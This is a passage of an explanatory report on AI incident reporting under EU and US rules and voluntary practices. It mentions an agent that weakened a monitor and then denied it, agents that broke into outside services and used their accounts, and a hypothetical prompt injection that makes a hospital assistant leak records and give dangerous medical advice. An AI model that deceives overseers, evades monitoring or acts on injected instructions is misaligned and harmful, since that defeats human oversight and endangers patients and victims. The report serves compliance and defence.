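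The code of practice is voluntary, but the law firm Freshfields points out that Article 55 separately requires developers of models with systemic risk to tell the AI Office about serious incidents. A developer that doesn't sign the code must still report, but can't rely on the code's timetable. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the 2026 changes, explains that the AI Office can now fine developers of these models and charge them up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a breach of the rules continues.

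Most of these periods start when the organisation learns of the incident, however long ago it happened. OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare portal in September 2026. A 72-hour limit for notifying victims would have required it to do so by mid-August.

### How Article 73 works, and when it starts

Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission (2025) lists the same four outcomes in its draft guidance.

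The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days at most. The 15 days can start when the deployer learns of the incident, "where applicable", so a provider whose customer waits ten days to tell it may have only five left. The provider can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

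Article 73 also requires the provider to tell the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining an agent's model or resetting its memory to see whether the fault disappears could break this rule, but cutting off its email access shouldn't. A team can avoid most of the problem by copying the system first and experimenting on the copy.

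The Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. The rules for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration will apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. For systems built into certain products covered by EU safety law, such as toys and lifts, they will apply from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2, 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities.

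Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it has little to apply to until the rules that classify systems as high-risk take effect, even though those rules and the requirements for such systems are in a different chapter of the Act. Some systems already on the market by then will also get a grace period.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* advises providers under the AI Office's exclusive supervision to report directly to that office. These providers are mainly companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model.

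Article 73 requires the provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights if another EU law already requires equivalent reports. The Commission's draft gives critical infrastructure under NIS2 as an example, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A similar limit applies to AI in medical devices. These limits are intended to avoid duplicate reports, but the authority in charge of AI may not receive reports of some of the worst physical harm as a result.

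The Commission was supposed to issue its guidance by August 2, 2025. It published a draft that September, and Latvia's central bank still listed it as a draft in August 2026. Providers therefore have the deadlines but no final advice on borderline cases.

### Incidents that no law in the table covers

In the triage section's laboratory test, an agent tried to contact 200 internet addresses and a gateway blocked every attempt. Nobody was hurt, no data leaked and no service stopped, so none of the seven rules requires a report. They also don't require one if a pharmacy's AI assistant gives a wrong dose and a pharmacist corrects it before anyone takes the medicine. Distillation through paid accounts doesn't fit any of the triggers either, unless it exposes personal data or involves a break-in.

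A developer whose frontier model weights are stolen may not have to report the theft to California, because SB 53 covers unauthorised access to weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. The EU code is stricter. It treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and requires a first report within five days.

California's other reporting triggers are also narrow. One is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Another is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-known control incident of 2026, but on a plain reading it meets neither trigger.

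The remaining trigger covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. OpenAI's agent that weakened a monitor and then denied it comes close to meeting this trigger. But the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and lawyers could easily disagree about whether the agent's deception did.

None of the seven rules clearly requires a laboratory whose agent breaks into an outside organisation to tell that organisation. The organisation may have to report the intrusion to its own regulators, but it first has to find out about it.

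### One incident and its deadlines

Suppose a hospital group in the EU has built an assistant on a model rented from a large US developer. The assistant reads referral letters, answers patients' questions and sends email. An attacker hides an instruction in a letter, and the assistant sends 2,000 patients' records to an outside address and tells 30 patients to stop taking their blood thinners.

The hospital discovers all this at 9 a.m. on Monday, January 11, 2027. On Wednesday it learns that one of the 30 has had a stroke, and tells the developer the same day.

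| When | Who tells whom | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The hospital telephones the 30 patients | No fixed deadline in any of the seven rules |
| Without undue delay | The hospital tells the 2,000 patients whose records leaked | GDPR |
| Tuesday, January 12, 9 a.m. | The hospital warns the national cybersecurity authority | NIS2 |
| Thursday, January 14, 9 a.m. | The hospital sends that authority a fuller notification and reports the leak to the data protection authority | NIS2 and GDPR |
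| Monday, January 18 | The developer reports to the AI Office, if the hijacking counts as a serious cybersecurity breach | EU code |
| Thursday, January 28 | The developer reports to the AI Office, if only the stroke counts | EU code |
| February 14 | The hospital sends its final report, if it notified on January 14 | NIS2 |

The most urgent call has no legal deadline, so a team that works through the laws first could spend Monday drafting the NIS2 warning while 30 people go without their medicine. The developer should plan to report by January 18, since it can send a short report before deciding which category fits. If the patient dies, the developer also has ten days from learning of the death to report it.

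CIRCIA doesn't apply to a European hospital. In California and New York, the developer's duty to report depends on whether an agent obeying an attacker counts as a loss of control and whether the law covers an injury in Europe. If the developer's lawyers think the answer to both is yes in New York, the 72-hour deadline there falls on Saturday, January 16, before either deadline under the EU code.

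Article 73 doesn't yet apply in January 2027. If the same thing happened a year later and the assistant also decided which emergency patients to see first, the assistant could count as high-risk. But the hospital would already be reporting under NIS2, so under the Commission's draft it would have to file an Article 73 report only for infringements of fundamental rights, which might include the leak but not the stroke.

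These reports go to different offices, which need different levels of detail. The hospital should keep one timeline and base every report on it, so that the data protection authority and the cybersecurity authority don't receive different start times for the incident. It should also tell the developer on Monday rather than Wednesday, because the same letter could work on other customers' assistants.

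### Practices 8 to 10

The voluntary October 2026 practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA fill part of the gap for outside victims. Under practice 8, according to National Law Review, a developer notifies everyone whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that weren't the final target. In the Hugging Face incident, that would include the four outside services whose accounts the agents used. The developer also gives the victims' responders timelines and transcripts, and shares lessons with others in the supply chain, such as the companies that run its evaluations.

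Practice 9 begins with legally required reports, including any owed to CISA and the police. The agencies then invite developers to report control incidents and near-misses to NIST's AI centre (CAISSI) and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. They want these voluntary reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, as well as which systems it compromised. An ordinary breach report would describe the stolen token but might omit why the agent looked for one.

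The blocked laboratory agent would therefore belong in a practice 9 report, even though no law covers it. Near-misses like this are useful because they are more common than disasters and nobody has to be hurt first. They are also easy to keep quiet, because neither agency can compel a developer to report them and the developer decides what counts as reasonably foreseeable.

A TechRadar contributor from Mitiga wants deployers to publish near-misses too. A laboratory can see which commands its agent sent to a company's database, but only the company can see what those commands did. The contributor also advises victims to report the intrusion to CISA, the police, their industry's information-sharing group and any platform whose interface the agent abused.

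The Vanguard USA reports that under Practice 10, on publication, the agencies want developers to share details with the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible". This sets no deadline, so a developer could argue for months that publication isn't feasible yet. The same article mentions a Senate bill that would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, but this would be another duty to the government, not the public.

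### Sharing among developers

Developers in the Frontier Model Forum already use it to share three kinds of information privately: weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as signs of an attack, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting.

Jailbreaks and stolen weights fit these categories well. A model that encourages self-harm is harder to classify, because nobody attacked it and it harms people one at a time. The channel is for developers, so a hospital or small software company can't rely on it, even though the companies that run the affected systems may need the information most.

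### What incident databases record

Public databases are open to everyone but contain less detail. The AI Incident Database, which McGregor directs, groups press reports about the same event and lists the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents from the news. In 2025, the OECD also published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The Commission wants EU reporting to align with this framework where possible, according to Freshfields.

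An entry for the hospital case might report that an assistant leaked records and that a patient had a stroke. Another hospital would need to know the model version, how the letter got into the prompt and which permissions let the assistant send email. Journalists rarely have these details, and the people who do may be under legal advice not to talk.

Violet Turri, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, addressed this problem at the NIST workshop. Her *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) gives three reasons why AI incidents are hard to document. Failures depend on the setting in which the system runs. They can arise at many points, including data updates, retraining and the response to an earlier incident. Investigators often can't determine why a system did what it did.

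Turri looks to aviation and cybersecurity as examples. Aviation reports cover the whole journey, from loading to disembarkation, and staff can report without being identified. Cybersecurity has standard names and numbers for known vulnerabilities, so two companies can tell when they are discussing the same flaw. AI developers have no equally settled way to name a model's tendency to do something such as weaken a monitor.

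Turri's proposals include a mandatory repository under federal oversight, with first-hand reports that officials can investigate, and an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers. Anonymity makes investigation harder because investigators can't easily verify a report if they don't know who sent it. To address this problem, NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation lets staff contact the reporter before removing identifying details. A federal AI repository could do the same, though a description of a rare system may still identify the company that runs it.

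Turri also suggests linking incident reports to government registers of AI systems. If the hospital's assistant were in such a register, officials could find other hospitals that use a similar design and warn them. The register would have to record design details such as the base model and the tools, because a public summary of a system's purpose wouldn't be enough to identify similar designs.

NIST plans to examine what AI incident reports should contain, according to MeriTalk. Until a common format exists, a team can remove personal data from the log fields it already keeps and attach them to its report.

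### Whether to disclose early

Early disclosure can protect other organisations that may have the same weakness. Irregular's faulty evaluation scenario affected several laboratories, and a warning from the first could have led the others to stop using it. Publicity can also make a company act. Cline acted only after Khan published the flaw in its sorting agent.

Companies have legal reasons to delay disclosure. A National Law Review article predicts that the new definition of a control incident will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits, so a company that uses the term publicly may help someone sue it. The October practices don't address legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. The article advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. That protects the company, but if everything goes through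 lawyers, a victim may wait weeks for a list of network addresses.

The Frontier Model Forum adds that governments should avoid information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. This concern is reasonable, because engineers will stop sharing information if every message might start a 72-hour reporting deadline. The Forum also opposes deadlines too short for thorough analysis. On this point its members' interests differ from the victims', and allowing an incomplete first report, as Article 73 does, is a better answer than a longer deadline.

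Confidential reports to a regulator reduce the legal risk but don't help other defenders unless the regulator passes on what it learns. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and requires the state to publish anonymised summaries once a year from 2027. A yearly summary can help lawmakers spot a trend, but it comes too late to help other companies whose systems have the flaw that was reported.

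Disclosure can also show attackers what worked. Khan's post gave anyone who read it a route to Cline's publishing tokens, one of which was still valid. The risk depends on which details are disclosed. Network addresses and file hashes help defenders search their logs and are of little use to a new attacker. The exact wording of a successful prompt injection helps attackers more than defenders, because defenders who block that wording will still miss a reworded version.

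A company can tell victims within hours which systems, accounts and times are involved, and send other developers the route of the attack as soon as it understands it. It can publish the full method once the people exposed have had time to fix the flaw. The first notice doesn't need to explain the cause or admit fault, so lawyers can approve a template before any incident.
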